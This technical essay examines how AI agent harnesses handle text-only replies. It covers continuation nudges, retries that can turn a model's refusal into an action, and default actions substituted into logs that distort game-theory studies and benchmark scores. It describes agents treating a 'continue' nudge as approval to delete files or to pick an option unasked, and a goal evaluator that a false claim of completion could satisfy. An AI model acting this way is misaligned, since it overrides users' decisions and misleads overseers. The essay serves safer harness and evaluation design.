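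According to gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's guidance, Codex considers starting another turn automatically only if the goal is active and within budget, the conversation is idle, and no user input or other work is waiting. Interrupting the agent pauses the goal. If a continuation turn contains no tool call, Codex suppresses the next automatic continuation.

This last condition is a sensible compromise. A stalled agent gets another chance, but an agent that answers the continuation with only text is not prompted again. However, the condition depends on tool calls, not on what the model decided. If the log-file agent lists the folder again and then repeats its refusal, the turn contains a tool call, so the condition would not prevent another continuation.

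Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a `/goal` command that uses an evaluator to judge whether the agent has met the user's condition. Anthropic warns that the evaluator relies on what Claude has put in the conversation and doesn't run commands or read files itself. If the condition is that certain files be deleted, a false claim that they are gone might therefore satisfy the evaluator. Even a justified refusal would leave the condition unmet.

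The table compares how these harnesses treat a text reply without a tool call.

| Harness | What happens after the text | What bounds further work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The run ends if the text has the desired type | The turn limit |
| Codex | The turn ends | The person decides whether to continue |
| Codex with a goal | The turn ends, but the harness may start another | The budget, or a continuation turn without a tool call |
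| Gemini CLI, check on | A second model decides who goes next | The session's turn limit, if the user sets one |
| Gemini CLI, check off | Control returns to the person | The person decides whether to continue |
| OpenHands SDK | The run ends | The person or program decides whether to continue |
| OpenHands with fake user responses | The harness tells the model to continue | Ten runs by default |
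| Inspect | The harness tells the model to proceed or submit | Limits on messages, time or tokens |
| Inspect with `submit=False` | The run ends | No further work by default |

### Asking again after a refusal

A harness can override a refusal without anyone intending it to. When Joshi tested Crewroom, a reply came back through one of its routes to model providers with the refusal in a separate field. Crewroom reported an empty response and asked the model again.

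A harness that checks only the text and tool-call fields can mistake a refusal for an empty reply, because both fields can be empty when the model has clearly refused in a third. The user then sees what looks like a technical fault. For most model families, Crewroom asks again up to twice after an empty reply, so a model that refused at first might get two more chances to comply.

Let ρ be the probability that the model refuses on one draw, and suppose the harness sends exactly the same request each time. If the draws are independent, the probability of getting an action within *n* draws is

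*P*(action) = 1 − ρ^*n*

If a model refuses 60% of the time, a harness that accepts the first reply gets an action 40% of the time. With the same model, a harness that treats refusals as errors and allows three retries samples up to four replies, so it gets an action 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴).

| Refusal rate per draw | Action on the first draw | Action within four draws | Action within ten draws |
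|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 87% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 34% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% |

The last row may be the most important for safety. A model that complies in only 1 of 100 draws is nearly four times as likely to act if the harness allows four draws. The harness is selecting which of the model's replies count, as it does when retries favor easily parsed actions.

As with retries after formatting errors, the effect is smaller if the failures cluster in certain tasks. If the model always refuses 60% of tasks and never refuses the others, the share of tasks with an action stays at 40%. An evaluator therefore needs to repeat individual tasks to see how consistent the refusals are.

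Inspect's `retry_refusals` option retries a request when the stop reason is "content_filter". UK AISI explains that a retry can succeed when a request is close to a filter's decision boundary. This makes the option reasonable in a test of coding ability, for example, where an occasional block by an overcautious filter is noise, but in a test of whether a model will help with something harmful, the block may be what the evaluator wants to measure.

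A refusal in ordinary text normally has a different stop reason, so this option would not apply to it. Under the finishing-tool rule, Inspect would instead send its standard message to proceed. The refusal stays in the conversation, and the model answers a new request that contains both the refusal and the nudge. The formula for independent draws no longer fits. If ρ₀ is the chance of refusing at first and ρ₁ the chance of refusing again after each nudge, then with *k* nudges

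*P*(action) = 1 − ρ₀ρ₁^*k*

With ρ₀ = 60% and three nudges, the harness's chance of getting an action depends heavily on ρ₁. The chance is 49% if the model usually repeats its refusal (ρ₁ = 95%) and 99.5% if a nudge usually changes its response (ρ₁ = 20%).

A model nudged after refusing could plausibly refuse again or comply. It may stay consistent with its refusal earlier in the conversation, much as the small models in Gumaan's experiments repeated their own failed calls. But a nudge usually arrives as a user message, and models give user messages considerable weight. The model cannot reliably tell that a program wrote "Please continue", so it may reasonably treat the message as coming from a person who read its objection and wants it to go ahead. Woo, Conde and Reviriego found that moving an error note into a new user message could change whether a Llama model stopped, which suggests that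 harness messages can strongly affect some models.

UK AISI's guide and OpenHands' FAQ give no figures for how often their nudges turn a refusal into an action. Researchers could measure this fairly directly by saving each conversation at the model's first refusal and making four copies. One copy would end there, a second would repeat the original request, a third would add the nudge, and a fourth would add a neutral message such as "Your reply has arrived." Comparing the nudge with the neutral message would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of giving the model another turn. A refusal rate from a full run with automatic nudges can't separate these effects, because it combines the model's first decision with the results of the harness's repeated prompting.

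### When nobody answers a question

Nudging the model to continue causes a similar problem when it has asked a question, because the nudge doesn't supply the answer. A user's bug report, *Agent proceeds with option B without waiting for explicit user choice*, describes an agent that offered three options and asked which one the user preferred. The harness then sent an automatic message: "The task appears incomplete. Please continue working on the remaining steps." The agent went ahead with one of the options.

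The task was incomplete because the agent needed an answer. The harness had marked the message as a system message for automatic continuation, so labeling a nudge as automatic may not be enough. The label would stop the model from mistaking the nudge for the person's reply, but the text also has to leave the model free to keep waiting. Joshi lists the same kind of fault among the cases a harness should test, with a "do the work now" nudge that acts on a question.

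If the log-file agent asks whether to delete a file that another program is using, the harness replies with an instruction to continue. If the agent reads this as a yes, it deletes the file, and the damage could be permanent. The transcript shows the harness's reply in the user's role, so someone who reads it later may think that the user approved the deletion.

OpenHands tells the model not to ask for human help. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where no human is available and the model can't do permanent damage outside the test. It also avoids pretending that someone has considered the model's question. But a model that follows the instruction has to guess whenever it lacks information, so the benchmark measures how well it guesses rather than whether it knows when to ask. In a real deployment, the same instruction would remove a useful safeguard.

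Another solution is to have the model ask questions through a tool call. The Claude Agent SDK has a tool called `AskUserQuestion`, and Anthropic explains that execution pauses until the application returns a response. The harness can then recognize the question and show it to the person without interpreting any text. Similarly, a harness that requires the model to always call a tool can provide a `no_op` or `complete_task` tool. The model may still ask questions in plain text, but a question tool makes the remaining text replies less ambiguous.

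### Whether to nudge

Nudging is easiest to justify for weak models and unattended work. A weak model may announce an action at almost every step without making the tool call, and a harness that ends the turn each time makes the model unusable. An evaluation that stops at the first such announcement may also record a failure on a task the model could have completed. If an agent stalls at midnight with nobody watching, it does nothing until someone checks on it in the morning. A person at the keyboard would probably have typed "continue", which would have fixed the stall.

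The case for treating a refusal as final is that many agents can decline only in text. If the harness keeps asking until the model complies, the model's willingness to refuse offers little protection, and a user who wants a harmful action doesn't have to retry by hand. Some refusals are also correct for reasons the harness can't check. The log-file agent may have read a notice that an auditor needs the files, while the harness detects only that there is no tool call.

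It helps to compare the costs of the two errors. Let *q* be the probability that a text reply is a stall, *C*ₛ the cost of ending the turn after a stall, and *C*ₙ the cost of nudging when the model had finished, refused or asked. Nudging has the lower expected cost if

*q* *C*ₛ > (1 − *q*) *C*ₙ, which means *q* > *C*ₙ / (*C*ₛ + *C*ₙ)

If overriding a decision (*C*ₙ) is four times as bad as losing the run (*C*ₛ), the harness should nudge only when the probability of a stall is at least 80%. If a person is watching, *C*ₛ is only the few seconds they need to type a reply, so nudging is rarely worth the risk. If the agent can only read files, *C*ₙ is mostly wasted tokens, so nudging is usually fine. Both are high for an unattended agent that can delete files, so telling stalls from decisions matters most there.

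That makes a single rule for all text replies hard to defend. A harness can at least check the provider's refusal labels first, so that it never treats a labeled refusal as an empty reply. It could then use a second model to judge the remaining text, as Gemini CLI's check does. Joshi mentions lists of typical phrases as a cheaper signal, but they miss announcements in other languages. The second model could also have a third option, besides "continue" and "finished", for replies that need a person.

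Joshi also offers a middle course for refusals. The harness keeps the text of the refusal, runs none of the calls in that reply, and asks the model once to continue without the refused part. Unlike a harness that sends "Please continue", this one accepts the refusal. The log-file agent could still compress the old files or write a report, but the request gives it no reason to delete them. This approach is a good default for a long task in which the model objects to one step, but it makes little sense if the model has refused the whole task.

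For stalled replies, Joshi allows up to three nudges, and the person can see each one with its correct count. The nudges could be worded more carefully than the examples above. One could read, "Your last reply contained no tool call, so nothing ran. Continue if you meant to act. Otherwise, state whether you have finished, are declining or need an answer." This would restart a model that had merely forgotten the call and let a model that had made a decision repeat it in a form the harness can record.

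## How substituted actions distort measured behaviour

Researchers use logged actions to measure how often a model bluffs, cooperates or takes risks. If the log doesn't mark the actions that the harness supplied, researchers count them as the model's choices. A simple formula describes the resulting error, and two researchers have published an unusually full account of how this error affected their own results.

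### The dilution formula

Suppose the log-file agent must decide whether to delete each of 100 files. It gives usable replies for 80 files and chooses to delete 60 of them. The other 20 replies are empty, and the harness enters "keep" each time. The logged deletion rate is 60%, although the model chose deletion in 75% of the decisions it made.

More generally, let *N* be the number of recorded actions and *m* the share that the harness substituted. Let *p* be the rate of the behavior among the model's real choices and *d* its rate among the substitutes. The real choices contribute (1 − *m*)*Np* instances of the behavior and the substitutes contribute *mNd*. Dividing the total by *N* gives the recorded rate:

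*r* = (1 − *m*)*p* + *md*

The error is therefore *r* − *p* = *m*(*d* − *p*). It grows with the share of substitutes and with the distance between the default and the model's usual behavior. A fixed default makes *d* either 0 or 1. If the harness had tossed a coin for each of the 20 files, *d* would be about 0.5 and the recorded rate about 70%.

An analyst who knows *m* and *d* can correct for the dilution using *p* = (*r* − *md*) / (1 − *m*). The recorded rate alone isn't enough, because a rate of 60% could come from this agent or from one that answered every time and chose deletion for 60 files.

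### What the lost choices could have been

Even the corrected rate *p* covers only the decisions for which the model gave a usable reply. Let *q* be the rate at which it would have shown the behavior in the lost cases. The rate over all decisions is then (1 − *m*)*p* + *mq*. Nobody observed *q*, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

(1 − *m*)*p* ≤ rate over all decisions ≤ (1 − *m*)*p* + *m*

For the log-file agent, the bounds are 60% and 80%. They differ by *m*, and testing more files doesn't bring them closer if the same share of replies goes missing. The recorded rate equals the lower bound when *d* is 0 and the upper bound when *d* is 1.

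Economists call this approach partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that many researchers still prefer a single number, even if it depends on fragile assumptions. Here, that would mean assuming that *q* equals *p*, i.e. that the lost decisions were like the others. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review, describes a related distinction that Horowitz and Manski drew in 1995. Data are "contaminated" if the errors are independent of the true values, and "corrupted" if they may not be. A brief server outage probably contaminates a log, while a token limit is more likely to corrupt it because it removes the decisions that took the most reasoning.

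There is good evidence that token limits don't remove replies at random. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models with a generous limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fewer than 1% of each model's replies hit the limit. On the harder AIME problems, the share ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%, and the four reasoning models had the highest rates. Losses can also differ widely between models on the same questions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that Qwen-3 32B hit the limit on 59.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions and LLaMA-3.3 70B on 0.5%.

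Finished and unfinished replies also get very different scores. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model limited to 512 tokens answered grade-school math questions correctly in 99.0% of its finished replies and 31.8% of those cut off. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports a 45-point gap in pass rates for Phi-4-reasoning-plus in one group of tasks, where 48.5% of its attempts hit the limit. By the dilution formula, these attempts lowered the overall pass rate by 0.485 × 0.45, or about 22 points. Such gaps exaggerate how much harder the questions with unfinished replies were, because a reply that stops before its answer usually fails even on an easy question. Differences in truncation rates are therefore better evidence of selection.

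### An audit of seven models in strategic games

*Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives the clearest example of dilution. Its first release, in March 2026, used 1,855 games to rank seven models by how well they reasoned about other players. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later checked the raw replies against the recorded moves and published a corrected version.

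The two most relevant games are a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a bluffing game. In the bluffing game, each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number, which may be higher than the one drawn. The higher claim earns 3 points. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. If the challenged claim was a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If it was honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the accused player gains 2.

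The harness allowed each reply 1,024 tokens, which hidden reasoning often used up before the model answered. When that happened, the harness recorded a claim of 1 with a threshold of 5 in the bluffing game, and defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These substitutes made up 29.7% of all rows in the bluffing game and 12.6% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, returned nothing in 1,274 of its 1,280 bluffing rows.

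The prompt told players not to claim less than their real number, but the harness didn't enforce this rule, and 25.9% of the rows in the log broke it. The default claim of 1 breaks it for five of the six possible draws, so the defaults alone would account for violations in about 25% of rows. Models that did answer rarely claimed too little.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun measured bluffing only for draws of 1 to 3. A claim of 1 can't be a bluff, so *d* is 0. In rounds 9 and 10, the models bluffed in 51.5% of 538 valid replies, but the log contained 806 rows. The harness had therefore supplied 268 of them, or 33.3%, and the formula gives

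*r* = (1 − 0.333) × 0.515 + 0.333 × 0 = 0.344

This is exactly the recorded rate. With the game's overall share of substitutes, 29.7%, the formula would give 0.362. The two differ by almost two points because more replies failed in the late rounds than in the early ones.

Cooperation shows the same pattern. The harness defaulted to defection, so *d* is again 0. In rounds 11 to 15, the models cooperated in 89.5% of valid replies and the harness supplied 15.1% of moves, which gives the recorded cooperation rate of 76.0%. Using the harness's overall share of moves, 12.6%, would have given 78.2%. The table, calculated from the published row counts, shows how that share changed during the games.

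| Rounds | Bluffing: substituted | Bluffing: valid | Bluffing: recorded | Cooperation: substituted | Cooperation: valid | Cooperation: recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 24.0% | 0.565 | 0.429 | 5.1% | 0.945 | 0.897 |
| 3–4 | 29.3% | 0.638 | 0.451 | 9.9% | 0.954 | 0.859 |
| 5–6 | 31.2% | 0.602 | 0.414 | 12.6% | 0.938 | 0.820 |
| 7–8 | 31.6% | 0.483 | 0.330 | 14.5% | 0.930 | 0.795 |
| 9–10 | 33.3% | 0.515 | 0.344 | 14.9% | 0.894 | 0.761 |
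| 11–15 | – | – | – | 15.1% | 0.895 | 0.760 |

A rising share of substitutes can create a trend or exaggerate one. Recorded cooperation fell by 13.7 points between the first and last rows of the table, but cooperation among valid replies fell by only 5.0. Almost two thirds of the apparent decline came from the harness. Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5%, which the first release interpreted as well-timed strategic defection. The share of substitutes probably grew because a longer game history leads to longer reasoning, although the audit didn't test this.

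Depending on what the missing replies would have been, late-round bluffing over all decisions could lie between 34.4% and 67.6%, and late-round cooperation between 76.0% and 91.1%. The range for bluffing is so wide that we can't tell how often these models as a group would have bluffed if they had all had room to answer.

Pooled rates also don't show which models' actions the harness replaced. In the log, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini have similar bluffing rates, 12.7% and 10.9%. GPT-4o-mini answered every time, so its low rate reflects its own choices, but GPT-5-mini gave a valid reply in only 14% of rows. If that share also holds for low draws, the formula implies that GPT-5-mini bluffed in about nine out of ten of its valid replies. This is close to the opposite of what the logged rate suggests, though it isn't a reliable estimate of the model's general behavior, since quick replies may favor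 particular moves.

Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out of tokens partway through a reply, but the parser still extracted an action from the unfinished reasoning, so these rows were not empty. Pechon-Elkins and Chun keep many of them but advise caution. Reasoning cut off while considering a bluff may mention a claim that the model would later have rejected, so even the "valid" columns may contain some moves the model did not choose.

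### Playing against a default

A substituted action also changes the other player's results. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 points and the cooperator earns nothing. Mutual defection earns each player 1 point, and mutual cooperation earns each 3. A program that always defects therefore earns either 5 points more than its opponent or the same amount in every round, so it can't finish a game behind.

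A player that defects in all 15 rounds would beat one that always cooperates by 75 points to 0. It would also beat a Tit-for-Tat player, who retaliates from the second round on, by 19 to 14. An opponent could draw only by also defecting in every round.

The harness supplied 78% of Kimi K2's moves in this game, all of them defections. The models that stayed in the corrected ratings had lost every game against Kimi K2. The first release used Elo ratings, which move points from the loser of each game to the winner, so Kimi K2 reached 1,886 points while the second-best model had 1,566. The other models lost rating points because they cooperated with a program that almost always defected.

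In the bluffing game, the same kind of failure had the opposite effect. A claim of 1 can at best tie, so Kimi K2 received the lowest rating there, 1,187. Its opponents gained rating points without outwitting anyone. Because the default threshold was 5, they could claim up to 4 without risking a challenge. A player who drew a 1 could bluff by claiming 4 and collect 3 points every time. This was a sensible response to the default, but it is poor evidence of how the player would bluff against an opponent that might challenge it.

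Kimi K2 had the highest average rating across the three games in the first release's ranking, even though only 14.0%, 0.5% and 21.7% of its moves in those games were valid.

In the corrected ratings, Pechon-Elkins and Chun leave out any model with less than half of its moves valid in a game, which removes the worst opponents. The valid columns in the table above, however, exclude only a model's own empty replies. They keep its replies to opponents whose moves came from the harness, so cooperation among valid replies may still be too low if some models were retaliating against substituted defections.

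### A default equal to the right answer

The study also included an auction as a control. Each player was privately given a value for the item, drawn from 0 to 100, and the higher bidder paid their own bid. The equilibrium bid, from which neither player can gain by deviating alone, is half the player's value. When a reply couldn't be parsed, the harness submitted that equilibrium bid.

Of Kimi K2's auction replies, 88.8% were unusable, so a model that hardly ever answered looked like a nearly perfect bidder. The formula explains how strong this effect is. If the default *d* equals the target, the recorded distance from the target is

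|*r* − *d*| = (1 − *m*) |*p* − *d*|

A model appears to play better when it fails to answer more often. With *m* = 0.888, only about 11% of any real error remains in the log. If a model's real bids averaged 80% of the item's value, far above the optimum, the log would show an average of about 53%.

Substituting optimal bids is the most misleading default in the study because researchers hope to see such bids from a strong model, so the results don't prompt an investigation. If a harness instead defects when a model returns no action, the behaviour looks odd and might prompt a researcher to check it.

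If the auction parser found no valid JSON, its second fallback was to take the first number in the reply as the bid. This overwrote between 1% and 11% of the bids of three models that had answered. A count of empty replies would miss these errors. Finding them requires comparing each recorded bid with the original text.

### The claims that did not survive

The audit led Pechon-Elkins and Chun to withdraw or revise most of their main findings:

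| Claim in the first release | What the audit found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing converged to within 4% of its equilibrium rate | The equilibrium was wrong, and defaults had lowered the recorded rate | Withdrawn |
| Kimi K2 was a sophisticated player in the Prisoner's Dilemma | The harness made 78% of its moves | Withdrawn |
| Models that predict a partner well are worse at bluffing (correlation −0.95) | Only four models had enough valid moves in both games | Unanswerable with these data |
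| Plain descriptions of the game eliminated bluffing | The analysis code reported missing data as a rate of zero | Replaced by a different result |
| The auction showed that the other games measured more than general strategic skill | Most of Kimi K2's bids were the default | Evidence compromised |
| A word-matching game was too easy to separate the models | Both players always received the same score, and a third of the moves were parser errors | Game dropped from the ratings |

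The first of these claims combined two independent mistakes. The first release gave the equilibrium bluffing rate for low draws as 0.340, but an exact solution of the game the models actually played gives two thirds. The defaults had also lowered the measured late-round rate from 0.515 to 0.344, so the models appeared to bluff at the equilibrium rate only because both figures were wrong.

The supposed trade-off between prediction and bluffing shows how default moves can create a correlation between two measures. Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini had the two highest ratings in the prediction game and the two lowest in the bluffing game, where the harness made most of their moves. Correcting the statistics still left a correlation of −0.81. Among the four models with enough valid moves in both games, it was −0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to +0.85. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so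 even a perfect correlation would have a two-sided *p*-value of 2/24, or 0.083. The audit shows that there was no valid evidence for a trade-off, but it doesn't settle whether one exists.

The result about plain descriptions came from a default in the analysis code. The alternative prompts produced records without a field that the code needed, so it found no observations and returned a bluffing rate of 0. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the raw records, they found that 1,199 of 1,200 moves were valid. Claude Haiku 4.5 had bluffed about as often as before, and GPT-4o-mini eight times as often. Defaults in analysis code can therefore distort results as much as defaults in a harness, even when the replies are usable.

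The first release suggested that sustained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma might require the explicit reasoning of a "thinking" model, since Kimi K2 was the only model whose choices tracked the payoffs. But Kimi K2's recorded behavior was mostly defection because that reasoning had used up the token limit. The error also spoils comparisons over time, because Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K2.5, returned no empty replies in later games. Comparing the two would mostly measure which model fit its answer into 1,024 tokens.

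### A default that works against the finding

If some substitution is unavoidable, a researcher can choose a default that makes the expected finding harder to obtain. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which in theory leaves the right strategy unchanged. When three attempts produced no readable choice, the harness recorded defection. They point out that this default can only lower the measured cooperation rate, so it can't explain the cooperation they report.

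This argument works well for measuring the level of cooperation. With *d* = 0, the recorded rate is the lower bound, so a recorded rate of 70% means that the model chose to cooperate in at least 70% of all decisions, regardless of why any replies failed. The same default would be a bad choice in a study meant to show that models defect.

The main finding, however, is a difference between payoff scales, and the argument doesn't apply to differences. Han and colleagues write that if failures varied with the payoff scale, they would shrink the measured differences rather than create them. This holds only if failures are most common where the model cooperates most. Suppose a model cooperates half of the time at every scale, but 10% of its replies fail at the largest scale and none at the smallest. The logged cooperation rates would be 45% at the largest scale and 50% at the smallest, even though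 the model chose to cooperate equally often at both.

The size of the failure rate is a stronger reason to trust the finding than its direction. Each collection run had a 2% tolerance for substituted moves. If the rate stayed below 2% at every scale, substituted moves could directly create a difference of at most two points. The smallest difference in the study was 8.1 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the largest was 63.6, for Grok 4.20.

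But the tolerance applied to a whole run, and a run that exceeded it was flagged rather than stopped. If a run covered all ten scales equally and every failure fell on one scale, the failure rate at that scale could reach 20% while the average stayed at 2%. For a model that cooperates 45% of the time, this would create a false difference of nine points, which is enough to account for the Claude result but far too small to account for Grok's. Failures seem unlikely to be that concentrated. Detailed records survive for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none of its 40,000 decisions needed even a retry. For the other four models, the released data don't show how often the harness used the default at each scale.

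In a repeated game, a default action is guaranteed to shift the level of cooperation in the expected direction only in the round where the harness uses it, because it can change how players act later. For example, some players follow a rule called Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If such a player starts to defect against an opponent who always cooperates, it does well and keeps defecting. If the opponent's reply then fails in round 5 and the harness enters defection, both players do badly, and the first player switches to cooperation. Both then cooperate from round 6 to round 10. The default removed one act of cooperation by the opponent but led to five by the first player. This is probably rare in practice.

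### Counting only valid outputs

The other approach is to leave substituted actions out of the behavioral rates. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) gave six models 480 positions from Ludo, a game in which players race four pieces around a board. The models had to work out the legal moves themselves. If a model chose an illegal move, the study recorded it before the harness replaced it with a random legal one. The study reports the share of invalid outputs separately and calculates all other rates from valid outputs.

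This makes *m* visible and removes *d* from the results, so the choice of default can't dilute them. However, *q* is still unknown. In one group of 40 positions, the player could either capture an opponent's piece or bring one of their own home. Qwen-2.5-7B brought its piece home in 100% of its valid outputs, and the study groups it with the "finishers". But 60% of its outputs were invalid, so if it always made a legal move, it would bring its piece home somewhere between 40% and 100% of the time.

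The uncertainty carries over to comparisons between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku made no invalid moves in these positions and finished in 88% of them, so the valid-only rates put Qwen ahead by 12 points. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives the bounds for a difference between two groups with missing outcomes. If groups 1 and 0 have valid-only rates *p*₁ and *p*₀ and lose shares *m*₁ and *m*₀ of their outcomes, the difference between their full rates lies between

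(1 − *m*₁)*p*₁ − (1 − *m*₀)*p*₀ − *m*₀ and (1 − *m*₁)*p*₁ − (1 − *m*₀)*p*₀ + *m*₁

With these limits, Qwen's finishing rate could be anywhere from 48 points below Haiku's to 12 points above it. The width of the interval is the sum of the two models' missing shares, so it is wide if either model has many failures.

An illegal move differs somewhat from an empty reply because the model did choose something. For someone who wants to know how Qwen plays, the most useful figure may be that it finished a piece in 40% of the positions. The 100% figure describes its preference only when it finds a legal move. Both figures are correct, but a table with only the 100% figure makes Qwen look consistent even though it is a weak player.

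Rates calculated only from valid outputs can also overrepresent easy decisions. Qwen made no illegal moves in the three groups of positions where the player had rolled a six and could move an existing piece or bring out a new one. In most other groups, more than half of its outputs were invalid. An average over all its valid outputs would give those three groups much more weight than they have in the test. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, in one of its analyses, compares models only on questions that all of them completed, so every model is scored on the same questions. But Qwen-3 32B finished only about 80 of the 198 science questions, so the comparison covers at most about 80, which are probably among the easier ones.

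Each Ludo position was a separate question, so no earlier substitution could affect a later choice. In a repeated game, removing the substituted rows doesn't remove their effect on later moves. In the ten-round game between two Tit-for-Tat players, the harness entered DEFECT for one unreadable reply in round 5, and the players cooperated in 14 of the 20 recorded moves, or 70%. Without the substituted move, the rate is 14 out of 19, or 74%. If the reply had been readable, the rate would have been 100%.

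An analyst could discard everything after the first substitution in each game. In this example, that leaves only cooperative moves and gives the right answer, but it also discards half the game. In data like Pechon-Elkins and Chun's, where failures were common from the first rounds, it would leave very little evidence about how models behave late in a game.

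## How benchmarks and training score unusable outputs

Most benchmarks give a model a set of tasks and report the share it solved, so every run needs a score, including one that ended with an unusable output. Developers who train models on such tasks also have to decide how to score unusable outputs, because the score becomes the reward.

### Scoring rules and a ranking reversal

A benchmark can count an unusable run as a failure, exclude it, rerun the task, or score the environment's final state regardless of how the run ended. In a game, it can also make the failing player forfeit.

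Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A solves 60, gets 25 wrong and ends 15 with an unusable output. Model B solves 64, gets 33 wrong and ends 3 with an unusable output.

| Rule for unusable runs | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 60.0% | 64.0% | B |
| Leave out | 70.6% | 66.0% | A |
| Run again once | 69.0% | 65.9% | A |
| Score the resulting state | 65.7% | 65.1% | A |

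The third row assumes that a second attempt has the same chances as the first, so model A recovers 60% of its 15 lost tasks. With unlimited reruns, the scores would approach those in the second row. The fourth row assumes that the unusable runs changed nothing and that 38% of tasks count as solved if the agent does nothing, as was the case in an established benchmark.

All four rules give some average credit *c* to an unusable run. If a model solves *s* tasks and has *u* unusable runs, its score out of 100 is

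score = *s* + *c* *u*

If *c* is the same for both models, A leads when *c* is above (64 − 60) / (15 − 3), or one third. Counting unusable runs as failures sets *c* to 0. Leaving them out is equivalent to setting *c* to each model's success rate on its other runs, which is 0.71 for A and 0.66 for B.

Someone who plans to use these models in the same harness should probably prefer B, since an unusable run leaves the work undone. For comparing how well the models do the tasks themselves, A's 70.6% might be a reason to prefer A, but only if the lost tasks were no harder than the rest, and token limits often remove the harder ones. If the provider's server was down, it makes more sense to rerun the task than to count the outage as the model's failure.

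Excluding unreadable runs also raises a model's score when it produces unreadable output instead of a wrong answer. If 20 of model B's wrong answers had been unreadable, its score would rise from 66.0% to 83.1% (64 of 77) without it solving any more tasks. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a model runs out of tokens whenever it is struggling.

### Forfeits and corrections in MindGames

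When models play against each other, one can win because another fails. *MINDGAMES* describes a competition for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. The organizers released 29,571 games. Each of the four games had its own rule for invalid actions, which here include malformed and missing ones. The last column gives the share of final-stage games with at least one recorded error.

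| Game | What the players do | After an invalid action | Games with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Two players divide troops among battlefields | One retry, then the player loses | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Three players talk, then cooperate or defect | The harness enters "cooperate" | 0.0% |
| Codenames | Two teams give and interpret one-word clues | An illegal clue loses the game, while other bad actions may only cost a turn | 38.6% |
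| Secret Mafia | Six players with secret roles vote each other out | Two bad votes in a row eliminate the player, while the harness silently corrects bad detective and doctor actions | 50.3% |

The organizers discarded games with timeouts, so the competition also left some runs out.

The organizers acknowledge that the harness turned each bad move in the Prisoner's Dilemma into cooperation and recorded no error, so the zero errors for that game don't show that every agent wrote valid moves. They kept the agents' original text in the released logs, so a researcher could still count the replacements.

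That count would be useful because replacing failed replies with cooperation affects who wins. Cooperating with a defector earns nothing, so an agent whose replies fail loses points when its opponent defects. The agent from the team In2AI won 97.9% of its 195 games. Some of its points may have come from cooperation that the harness supplied for its opponents, and the published error tables can't rule this out. *MINDGAMES* places this game among those with the most interpretable rankings, which seems too generous until someone has counted the replaced moves.

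Secret Mafia has the opposite problem, because its errors are visible and very common. The top agent in the division for small open models, entered by the team RLGaming, made an error in 4 of its 130 games. At least one opponent made an error in 129 of the 130, and an opponent's fatal error ended 61. Games that ended early averaged fewer than three turns, while a normal game lasts 8 to 12. A high rank is therefore mainly evidence that an agent kept producing legal moves while others failed, and much weaker evidence of skill at deception, which the game is supposed to test.

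The organizers propose two warning thresholds. If more than roughly 30% of games contain an error and the median failed game ends before half its expected length, they advise reading the ranking as a measure of robustness to opponents' failures. They put Secret Mafia in this category. Codenames exceeds the first threshold, but its failed games ran for a larger share of their expected length, and the organizers treat it as an intermediate case. The organizers set the thresholds using the same four games they classify, so the thresholds still need to be tested on other data.

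They can also miss a problem that affects one agent. Colonel Blotto had errors in only 8.5% of games, well below the first threshold. But in its small-model division, the fourth-ranked agent, Corleone, won about 73 of its 183 games (39.9%), and 71 of those wins were forfeits by opponents. Corleone won only about two of the 112 games that ended without an error, so leaving out forfeits would reduce its win rate to about 2%.

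Nearly all of these forfeits seem to have come from one opponent, the fifth-ranked agent Odyssean, which forfeited 77 of its 79 games. The four agents ranked above it won 77 games by forfeit between them and forfeited none. The matchmaking had apparently paired Corleone repeatedly with an agent that couldn't write a valid move.

The organizers recommend reporting the forfeit rates of each agent and its opponents next to the ranking. In this case, those two rates are enough to reveal the problem.

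### Credit for doing nothing

A benchmark that scores the resulting state can give an unusable output full marks. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a benchmark from the company Sierra, the agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop, and a program checks the database after the conversation. When a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply leaves it unchanged, just as an agent that explains the rule does.

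Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The empty agent passed only 6% of the shop tasks, where the correct result less often leaves the database unchanged.

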